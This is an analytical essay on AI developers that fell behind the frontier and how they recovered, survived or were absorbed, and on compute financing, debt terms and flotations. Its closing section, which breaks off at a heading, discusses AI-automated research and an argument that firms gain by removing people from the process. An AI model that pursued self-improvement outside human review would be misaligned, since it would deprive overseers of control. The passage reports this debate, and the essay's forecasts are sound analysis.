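Since late 2022, at least twelve well-known developers of large general models have fallen behind the leaders, and apparently none of them has shut down. Google and Meta got back to the frontier or close to it. Five smaller companies are still independent but don't compete to build the best model, and other firms absorbed all or part of the remaining five.

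| Developer | Fell behind | What it did | Latest known position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2022–2025; mid-2026 | Replaced its AI leadership, released Gemini 4 | Third on Artificial Analysis's index, November 2026 | Lower profit |
| Meta | April 2025 | Rebuilt its AI team, bought far more compute | Sells models near the frontier, November 2026 | Lower profit |
| Cohere | 2023 | Focused on businesses and governments | Raising money, October 2026 | Survival behind the frontier |
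| Mistral | 2024 | Sold European control over AI | Valued at nearly €12 billion, 2025 | Survival behind the frontier |
| AI21 | 2023 | Focused on businesses | In reported sale talks, December 2025 | Survival behind the frontier |
| 01.AI | 2024 | Stopped training its largest models | Builds business software, 2025 | Survival behind the frontier |
| Stability AI | 2023 | Took rescue money, focused on media tools | Independent, 2025 | Survival behind the frontier |
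| Inflection | 2023 | Licensed its models to Microsoft, which hired most staff | Remnant sells to businesses, 2025 | Absorption |
| Adept | 2023 | Licensed its technology to Amazon, which hired most staff | Small remnant, 2024 | Absorption |
| Character.AI | 2024 | Licensed its models to Google, which hired the founders | Runs a chatbot app, 2025 | Absorption |
| Aleph Alpha | 2023 | Stopped training large language models | Agreed to join Cohere, April 2026 | Absorption |
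| xAI | Late 2025 | Merged into SpaceX | Trains Grok inside SpaceX, October 2026 | Absorption |

The dates in the second column are approximate. Most of the smaller companies never led the field. They had respectable models for their time and then couldn't keep up, usually after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

### Google fell behind twice

Google had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but didn't release it for fear of disrupting its main business, according to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Bergen and Purnell recalled in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (2025) that after ChatGPT appeared, analysts, a Google engineer and a former Google chief executive said the company had fallen behind. Google's first recovery took three years. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was arguably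 the best model in the world, and Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI.

Google's second fall took only a few months. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Google still shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index with OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised the new flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it didn't arrive. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded several candidates because they weren't much better than its small, cheap Flash models.

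Google was also losing people. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), half a dozen current and former employees linked the late releases to poor morale. In late July, the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網 reported in *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026) that SemiAnalysis had ranked Google fifth. SemiAnalysis attributed this mainly to a contract that promised Anthropic up to a million of Google's own AI chips and gave Google no right to take them back.

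On August 5 Google replaced the leadership of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management, and Jeff Dean left with three other senior researchers to found a start-up. Two days later, Kan and colleagues put Gemini in eighth or ninth place and wrote that Google's odds of reaching the top again had "dropped to zero". They considered whether new leaders could start afresh, but thought Google was too bureaucratic and timid for that to help.

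Their forecast failed within three months. On September 30, Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon, which tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), put Google back among the top three laboratories. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place outright with a score of 59, a point or two more than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

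Google regained a place among the leaders, but Carbon's lead was narrow and brief. Google again limited the model to selected users, and Opus 5.5 was still better at coding, where much of the revenue is. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. It scored 61, which placed it third behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

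Google's fast recovery suggests that it was never as far behind as it looked. Eight weeks is very little time to plan, train and test a flagship model, so the old leadership had probably started much of the work on Gemini 4. Rankings cover only released models, so they can't show what a developer has in training. It would have been wrong to conclude from Google's public models in August that it could no longer compete, because they reflected a failed release rather than a permanent loss of ability.

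The recovery was expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion. Huxiu reports that the shares fell by more than 10% after hours. It is hard to say how much the recovery cost, because Alphabet also builds data centres for its cloud customers and only part of the capital spending went into Gemini.

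Some of those cloud customers are Gemini's rivals. Kan and colleagues estimated that Gemini's revenue was running at an annual rate of $12 billion in the second quarter, and expected Google's sales of computing and chips to outside AI customers to reach about $200 billion a year by the end of 2027. Alphabet can therefore profit from AI even when its own models do badly. This protects the company but also gives its managers a reason to sell chips that Google DeepMind needs.

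### Meta spent eighteen months getting back

In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 models were the best open-weight models available. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed, and critics alleged that Meta had trained it on the answers to benchmark questions. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer. Meta also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as *Life After Llama* recounts.

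Meta then went a year without a major new model, until it released Muse Spark in April 2026. Evidence on its quality was mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, found that it trailed two Chinese open-weight models on most benchmarks, though they thought Meta's rapid improvement mattered more.

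They gave Meta the best chance of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic because it was building up data, talent and compute at once, but warned that the effort was still at an early stage and could fail. Advertising income was funding five data-centre sites of at least a gigawatt each, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta also reassigned about 3,000 engineers to write practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error. Frontier laboratories pay outside suppliers $5,000 or more for one good coding task, so few stand-alone companies could afford to copy this.

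By August, Muse Spark 1.2 had tied with SpaceX's Grok 4.5 for third place among US laboratories, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), describes a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months earlier. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch, two points below Claude Opus 5.5, according to Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

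The ordinary Muse Wonder, which Meta sells to software developers, looks weaker. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, so earlier and later scores aren't comparable. Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. But Muse Wonder beat Carbon on a test of office work. Meta is back at the frontier in some uses but well short of it in others.

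Meta has also caught up much less in the market than in technology. Patience points out that it has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder through. In December 2026, Pejic judged in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that Meta and SpaceX still had little clout in the AI market. Meta can tolerate this for now because it mostly wants AI for its own apps and advertising.

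### Living without the best model

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, sells models to businesses and governments that want to keep control of their data. It has never had a hit chatbot, and its models are well behind the leaders'. Its annualised revenue still reached about $240 million at the end of 2025.

Cohere has become much more valuable while falling much further behind Anthropic in value. Investors valued it at $6.8 billion in August 2025. In October 2026 it completed the first part of a funding round, according to the research firm Sacra. It is seeking up to 7 billion Canadian dollars at a valuation of 35.7 billion (about 25 billion US dollars), more than three times the 2025 figure. That valuation is still a proposal, because Cohere hasn't said how much it has raised so far. It would be less than 2% of the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic went public.

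Its backers include the Canadian government and Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. They have reasons to support a supplier that isn't American, even if its models are weaker. Mistral, in Paris, benefits from the same demand. It still trains its own models, and its annualised revenue reportedly passed $400 million in early 2026. Such customers won't automatically switch to a better model from OpenAI, but only a limited number of customers will accept a weaker model for the sake of control.

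AI21, an Israeli company, released a language model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2021 and later turned to business customers. At the end of 2025, the newspaper Calcalist reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy AI21 for $2 billion to $3 billion, up from a valuation of $1.4 billion two years earlier. Nvidia was reportedly most interested in AI21's roughly 200 employees. If so, the price reflects the scarcity of AI researchers more than the value of AI21's models.

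01.AI left frontier training altogether. The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded the company in Beijing in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $1 billion within eight months. In early 2025, Lee said it would stop training the largest models, and part of the team moved to a laboratory run with Alibaba. Free open-weight models had helped make 01.AI's own models unprofitable. The company then began to sell business software built on DeepSeek's open-weight models.

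Stability AI came closest to closure. It became famous in 2022 for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and it also trained language models. By early 2024 it was running out of money, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned. New investors put in about $80 million that June. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released it from $300 million in future payments. Stability AI survived as a maker of tools for film, music and advertising, at the expense of both its suppliers and its shareholders.

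### Investors, staff and the mission

In 2024 three start-ups each made a similar deal with a large technology company. The large company hired the founders and many of the staff and paid to license the technology, but the start-up continued to exist. Such a deal is quicker than a takeover, and the large companies may have hoped to avoid a merger review. The UK competition authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger anyway, but allowed it.

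| Developer | Buyer | Earlier valuation | Reported value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, 2024 | $4 billion | about $650 million |
| Adept | Amazon, 2024 | about $1 billion | about $330 million |
| Character.AI | Google, 2024 | $1 billion | about $2.7 billion |
| Aleph Alpha | Cohere, 2026 | not published | about 10% of the merged company |
| xAI | SpaceX, 2026 | $230 billion | $250 billion in SpaceX shares |

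Investors mostly came out better than the fall in valuations suggests. The payment for Inflection was about a sixth of its last valuation, but early reports said its investors would recover slightly more than they had put in. Adept's investors roughly broke even, and Character.AI's did well. Breaking even is a poor result for venture investors, who need a few large gains to make up for many losses, but it is far better than losing everything.

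Aleph Alpha's investors may also have avoided a loss. The company was founded in Heidelberg in 2019 and was at first Germany's answer to OpenAI. It later gave up large language models for specialised business software, according to a news story that Infinity Compliance reprinted. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that it announced a merger with Cohere in April 2026, and that Cohere's shareholders would own about 90% of the combined company. Investors last valued Cohere at $7 billion before the deal. If its shareholders' 90% is worth that much, the 10% left for Aleph Alpha's shareholders is worth about $780 million. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* puts Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding round at over $500 million, though part of that was research contracts and licences rather than investment.

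Staff do best if the buyer wants them personally. Microsoft took most of Inflection's 70 or so employees, and Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. Google hired only about 30 of Character.AI's staff. The rest stayed at Character.AI, which soon stopped training large models and built on other developers' models instead. By mid-2025 it had revenue of about $30 million a year. Google had paid a lot to bring back Character.AI's founders, but one of them, Noam Shazeer, was at OpenAI two years later.

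When a developer falls behind, its original mission usually suffers most. Inflection wanted to give everyone a kind and supportive personal AI called Pi, but now sells to businesses. Adept wanted to build an agent that could operate any software, and Amazon took over that project for its own purposes. Aleph Alpha's founder had already been forced out when the merger was announced. German politicians had hoped for a German-controlled developer of frontier models, but will get a Canadian-led company that promises to use European data centres. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) presents this as a gain for European independence, but Schwarz Group is financing the deal and has a cloud business to promote.

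Inflection's case also suggests that weak models don't explain every absorption. Less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal, the company released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Its larger problem was that Pi had about a million daily users but almost no revenue, so a better model might only have delayed the sale.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI is an unusual case because Elon Musk controlled both the developer and its buyer. Fortune (2026) describes his stated aim for xAI as a "truth-seeking" AI. He merged it with the social network X in 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026, and in May he said that he would dissolve it as a separate company, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceXAI Takes Off* (2026).

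Before xAI merged with SpaceX, it ranked second among AI laboratories in the computing capacity it owned but fifth in adoption of its models, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. The Decoder's *Musk merges money losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* cited a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies in which 78% used OpenAI, 44% used Anthropic, and xAI didn't register.

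In May, SpaceX leased Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) reported that Musk said SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. By July, SpaceX was selling $26 billion a year of computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Kan and colleagues. This is far more than xAI ever earned from Grok, and it means that a developer with large data centres has a valuable fallback in renting them out while chips are scarce.

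xAI's investors received SpaceX shares, which they could sell on the stock market after SpaceX listed in June. The research goes on, and Grok 4.5 was close to the frontier in the summer. Musk is still in charge, so the mission has probably changed less than in the other four cases. The main loss is that Grok now has to compete for money with rockets and satellites, as Gemini does with Google's cloud business.

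### Does a rich parent make the difference?

Both developers that returned belong to companies that earn very large sums from advertising. None of the ten that began as stand-alone companies has regained or reached the frontier since falling behind, though xAI came close after it joined SpaceX. The obvious explanation is that a rich parent can pay for a second attempt. Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI alone was about twice Cohere's value at the time. Meta could also go a year without releasing a major model. Zhang and colleagues estimate from OpenRouter sales that a large developer that did so would lose about seven eighths of its market share. A company that sells nothing else would find that hard to survive.

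To get a rough idea of how strong the pattern is, suppose that two of the twelve developers were going to recover and that having a rich parent made no difference. There are 12 × 11/2 = 66 possible pairs, so the chance that the pair would be Google and Meta is 1 in 66, or about 1.5%.

The result depends heavily on who is on the list, though. Amazon is as rich as Google, but its own models haven't reached the frontier. Anthropic trailed GPT-4 for about a year from March 2023 and later took the lead, without a parent. Adding both gives fourteen developers, three of them with rich parents, and three recoveries. The chance that at least two of the three recoveries would fall to the rich parents is then

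(3 × 11 + 1)/364 ≈ 9%.

If Meta's recovery is too incomplete to count, the original list has only one recovery, and the chance that it would be Google's or Meta's is 2 in 12, or 17%. The pattern is plausible because its mechanism is plausible, but fourteen companies are too few to establish it.

Anthropic's case also makes the distinction between a parent and an investor less clear. By the end of 2023, when Anthropic's revenue was still small, Amazon and Google had together agreed to invest up to $6 billion in it. A stand-alone developer can evidently recover if rich companies believe in it. A rich parent doesn't guarantee success, either. Microsoft had an early lead in AI coding with GitHub Copilot and access to OpenAI's technology, and Kan and colleagues think it wasted both. It can sell other developers' models instead, so it has less need for its own to succeed.

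The list is also biased towards companies that people remember. It would leave out a start-up that raised $20 million, trained a mediocre model and shut down without an announcement, so closure is probably more common than zero in twelve. The list is biased in the other direction too, because a spectacular fall like Inflection's attracts more attention than a small company that makes a living from translation or customer service.

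All of this happened in less than four years, while money for AI was plentiful and researchers were scarce. A struggling developer could nearly always find a larger company that wanted its staff, or a government that wanted a national champion. Such rescues would be harder to find in a slump, when every developer needed one at once. The stand-alone companies that fell behind also owed relatively little. Stability AI's suppliers could afford to write off $400 million in debts and future payments, but Anthropic's commitments are more than two thousand times as large.

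## Can a developer that is behind still finance its compute?

A developer that has fallen behind needs roughly as much compute as its rivals to catch up, but it has less revenue to pay for it. Investors, lenders or a parent company have to cover the difference. If they judge the developer by its latest models, as its customers do, it can lose customers and funding at the same time.

### How the financing spiral works

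A financing spiral starts when customers leave a developer for a better model and its revenue falls short of its plans. Investors then value the company at less, so it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and lenders want higher interest or a guarantor. The developer buys less compute than it had intended, so its next model is weaker. More customers leave, and the next funding round is harder still.

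The speed depends on how strongly customers respond to a gap in quality and how much a gap in compute sets a developer back. Take two rivals that charge the same prices and spend the same fraction of their revenue on compute, with no outside money. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the leader's revenue is e^(θL) times the follower's, where L is the follower's lag in years and θ is about 2.74. The leader then also has e^(θL) times as much compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g of 12 each year, the follower's next lag is

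ln(e^(θL))/ln g = (θ/ln g) × L ≈ 1.1 × L.

A lag of six months grows to 6.6 months and then to 7.3, so the gap widens slowly. But the factor could be anywhere from 0.8 at the low end of the range for θ, where the gap closes by itself, to 1.4 at the high end. The calculation leaves out distillation and customers who are slow to leave, both of which help the follower.

Outside money makes a larger difference than any of this. If investors raise the follower's budget to half of the leader's, a six-month lag falls to just over three months. A developer that is behind can therefore recover as long as somebody keeps funding it, so its debt terms and investor sentiment matter a great deal.

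### Bills for years, customers by the month

Compute commitments make the spiral more dangerous because a developer signs them long before it knows what it will sell. Anthropic's prospectus describes such contracts in unusual detail, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) goes through the terms supplier by supplier. The Google figure below is the slightly higher one from the November amendment.

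| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic uses less | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | Pays the shortfall | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036 | Pays the shortfall | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | Still owes the minimum | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
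| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Can leave early and owe less | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for Google's chips | $125 to $150 billion (estimate) | delivery 2028–2031 | Depends on delivery and deployment | Not given |

Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies total $276.2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. A late data centre therefore delays both the payments and any revenue Anthropic hoped to earn from it.

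The SpaceX contracts are the easiest for Anthropic to leave. Anthropic initially agreed, in May, to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). The bill will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic could stop spending about $37 billion a year by giving notice in 2027. SpaceX can also give notice, and might do so if it wanted the chips for Grok, so Anthropic can't count on keeping them.

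Most of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate and 4% of what it owes the three cloud companies.

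Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay these bills, and so far it has. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Customers can leave without notice, but the same flexibility let them multiply their orders in 2026.

One of Anthropic's sources of money could start a spiral by itself. Under an agreement from March, Google will provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic asks for it by December 2030, but Google can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses certain targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic has beaten these targets in the past. Still, a revenue shortfall could delay the money when Anthropic most needs it. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, which becomes available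 as Anthropic takes on more computing capacity, so it would be of little help if Anthropic were trying to shrink.

The three cloud companies own shares in Anthropic, so they have a reason to be lenient with it. A supplier that forced Anthropic into bankruptcy over an unpaid bill would destroy part of its own investment and lose one of its largest customers. It would more likely let Anthropic pay later in exchange for more shares or more control. This makes a developer in trouble less likely to close but more likely to lose its independence.

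### Lenders want a guarantor

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that separate companies, rather than Anthropic itself, borrowed nearly $50 billion, bought chips and began building. They will repay the lenders out of what Anthropic pays to use the equipment.

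The larger part is $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into service, promised to cover most of the lenders' possible losses on $30 billion of it. The main guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. Investors lent the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee at 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points overstates what the guarantee is worth, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first. Google gave a similar promise for the rent on five data centres, whose developers borrowed another $15.2 billion.

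Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its best evidence is that much of this debt was in place before Anthropic's revenue took off. Investors were evidently willing to bet on a fairly small company, but it was growing very fast and had two rich suppliers willing to act as guarantors. A shrinking developer would have to find a guarantor just when that guarantor was more likely to have to pay. Lenders who accept 8.5% interest when a company is growing may refuse to lend at any interest rate when it is shrinking.

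Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for companies including OpenAI, using the same guarantee arrangement as Anthropic's.

### Is it worse to buy too much compute or too little?

Google's Sundar Pichai said in July 2024 that for Google the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, Fierce Network reported. He was answering a question about whether the company might be building too much, after its capital spending had nearly doubled in a year to $13.2 billion a quarter. Nine quarters later, spending was about four times as high. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in a podcast interview in September 2025. He said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he thought Meta ran a greater risk by being too slow.

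In February 2026, Dario Amodei warned on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI developers could overspend on compute. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to decide then how much compute to have in 2027. Its revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and took in only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He said a developer would destroy itself if its forecast was off by only a year.

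An example shows why these executives can disagree and all be right about their own companies. Suppose that each dollar of compute can support up to two dollars of sales. A developer commits to either $50 billion or $150 billion of annual compute before it knows whether demand will be $100 billion or $300 billion.

| | Demand is $100 billion | Demand is $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $50 billion of compute | $50 billion profit | $50 billion profit, but $200 billion of sales turned away |
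| Buy $150 billion of compute | $50 billion loss | $150 billion profit |

The large purchase earns $100 billion more than the small one if demand is high and $100 billion less if demand is low. If only one year's profit matters, the developer should make the large purchase when it thinks high demand is more likely than not.

Each mistake can also do lasting damage. Customers who can't get served may settle with a rival, which costs the developer X billion dollars of future profit. A developer that can't pay its bills may go bankrupt, which costs it B billion. If high demand has probability p, the large purchase is better when

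p > (100 + B)/(200 + X + B).

Let the developer's future be worth $500 billion, all of which it could lose in either way.

| Developer | Lost with its share (X) | Lost in bankruptcy (B) | Large purchase pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich parent, customers come back | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Rich parent, customers gone for good | 500 | 0 | 14% |
| Stand-alone, customers come back | 0 | 500 | 86% |
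| Stand-alone, customers gone for good | 500 | 500 | 50% |

A company with a rich parent or other large businesses can absorb the loss if it buys too much compute. If such a company, Google or Meta for example, believes the market is winner-take-most, it should buy a great deal of compute even if it thinks high demand is unlikely, because buying too little would be worse. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Alphabet's revenue had grown 24% in a year and its cloud revenue 82%. While its cloud business grows that fast, Google can probably rent out machines that Gemini doesn't need. A stand-alone developer with the same belief could lose everything by buying too much or too little, so it has to judge which level of demand is more likely.

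Amodei's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that buying more compute is worthwhile if a competitor is buying more. Amodei agreed that there was some gain but thought it was limited, because each additional dollar spent on research improves a model less. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, uses half of it to serve $150 billion of sales and half for research, and makes a profit of $50 billion. Spending another $20 billion on research would increase its research compute by 40%.

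At the growth rate assumed above, a factor of 1.4 equals about 1.6 months of progress. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, that lead would move two equal rivals from a 50/50 split to about 59/41. The company that spent more would gain some $27 billion of revenue, or $18 billion after serving costs, in return for its $20 billion. It would roughly break even if its rival did nothing, but both would be worse off if the rival matched the spending. Spending much more could win a larger lead, but it would also raise the risk of insolvency.

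Amodei's illustration also shows how losing customers can free compute for research. If the developer's sales halve to $75 billion, it loses $25 billion a year because it still has to pay for all its compute. But serving the remaining customers takes only $25 billion of that compute, which leaves $75 billion for research, 50% more than before. Long contracts thus interrupt the spiral at the step where the laggard would buy less compute, and they let it try to catch up with ample compute for as long as its cash lasts. If it doesn't catch up, it will collapse more suddenly than a company that could have cut its costs along the way.

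A developer can also commit to little compute and rent more at short notice if demand is high. In the example, serving the extra $200 billion of sales takes $100 billion of compute at contract prices. At twice that price, the developer would make no profit on the extra sales, but it would keep the customers. Anthropic's short-term rentals in the third quarter of 2026, for example, contributed to a small operating loss, which is much less serious than the bankruptcy Amodei had warned about. But renting works only while someone has spare machines.

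### Anthropic's flotation

A stand-alone developer with enough cash could take nearly the same risks as a division of Google. In the example, five years of low demand would cost the over-committed company $250 billion, and it would survive if it held that much in cash.

Anthropic now has about that much. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the range it had proposed (Anthropic, 2026). That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The sale closed two days later and raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. All seven sell chips or computing, so they can expect some of the money back as orders.

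Anthropic's sale raised $117.6 billion before fees. According to Mowshowitz, the company already had $131 billion on hand, for a total of about $249 billion. If its revenue leveled off at $68 billion a year, its commitments cost the expected average of $106 billion a year, and its other expenses stayed at the second-quarter rate of about $20 billion a year, it would run short by $58 billion a year. Its cash would then last a little over four years, enough time for several generations of models. If revenue fell by half instead, the cash would last less than three years.

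The sale also followed a disappointing quarter. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's in practical use. Revenue still rose by nearly half, and investors supplied the largest sum any company has raised in a flotation. A few months of weaker models evidently didn't deter them, though a year of them might have.

### Is OpenAI in a "down-round trap"?

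OpenAI has the harder problem, because it spends about twice what it takes in and has postponed its flotation until 2027. Pejic, writing in Fortune in December, argues that Anthropic's share sale has made matters worse. Investors can now buy shares in a larger and healthier AI company, so they would demand a heavy discount on OpenAI's, and a flotation would value OpenAI well below the $1.25 trillion that private investors recently agreed to. Selling shares at a lower valuation than before would raise less money and damage confidence in the company. Pejic concludes that the race is now between Anthropic and Google.

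The valuations partly support this argument. At $83 a share, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, or 30% less than $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's losses would justify an even lower multiple.

But the comparison depends on Anthropic's share price, which by Pejic's own account passed $110 on December 1, up from about $82 a week earlier. At $110, the same calculation values OpenAI at nearly $1.2 trillion, and most of the discount disappears. Revenue growth could remove the rest. Even at the lower multiple, OpenAI would be worth $1.25 trillion if its revenue reached about $14 billion a quarter, 42% more than in the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, shows that revenue grew by more than that in that quarter alone.

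A down round would also do less harm than the word "trap" suggests. If OpenAI raised $100 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, the new investors would own 7.4% of the company, compared with 10.2% at $880 billion. Existing shareholders would resent the difference, employees would find their shares worth less than they thought, and some earlier investors might have a right to compensation, but OpenAI would still have the $100 billion. The danger is that investors won't put up enough money at any price OpenAI is willing to accept.

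OpenAI's latest fundraising is mixed evidence on whether a developer that is behind can still finance its compute. In November, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported the first instalment. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but cut the round to at most $20 billion after AI shares fell sharply, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026). The new valuation is almost 50% higher than in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at $852 billion, but the round will bring in at most about a sixth as much money.

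The amount a developer raises matters more than its valuation for paying compute bills. Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which pay them back before ordinary shareholders if the company does badly, so the valuation exaggerates what they think the whole company is worth. At its third-quarter rate of loss, $20 billion would last OpenAI less than six months. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of the money it raised in March is left. The March round probably explains why a difficult first half of 2026 did OpenAI so little harm, because it secured the money to keep training before growth faltered.

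OpenAI is also not a developer that has fallen behind. Artificial Analysis ranks its newest model and Anthropic's as the two best available, and OpenAI's sales growth has recovered. Its weakness is financial, so its fundraising can show that investors still back a developer with excellent models and enormous losses. But it is little evidence of how they would treat one whose models had been clearly worse for a year. No stand-alone developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has yet been in that position.

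OpenAI cut its funding round while its growth was recovering, because other companies' share prices had fallen. A stock market slump could start a financing spiral in the same way, by leaving a developer short of compute before its models fall behind its rivals'.

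## Could AI-driven research make a lead permanent?

Followers have caught up partly because leaders relied on human researchers, who change employers, publish papers and get only so much done in a day. The first developer to automate its research with AI could improve its models much faster than rivals still using human researchers. The improved models would be better at research, so the gap would keep growing. On this view, the recoveries of the past four years don't indicate whether followers will be able to catch up in the next four. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies "stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first", which gives them a reason to take people out of the process as soon as they can.

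### "Closing the loop"

*When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's engineers went from writing all their own code to delegating hours of work to AI agents. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves, so Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't reached that stage and that reaching it wasn't inevitable.

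As Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it never automates AI research with its own models. That doesn't settle what happens to a developer that does so three months after a rival.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus on November 2 that it may soon reach the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy, though it thought no existing model had crossed it. Anthropic also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice large speed-ups in its own research. It doesn't intend to let Claude design and train frontier models without effective human oversight, even once that becomes possible. If Anthropic keeps to this, human review will limit how fast its AI-driven research can go.

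Forecasts of when AI could do all the work of AI research vary. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Most of the researchers Gladstone AI interviewed for an October report expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). But "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from AI that helps with research to AI that does all of it, so these forecasts may not be about the same event.

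### What a three-month lag is worth

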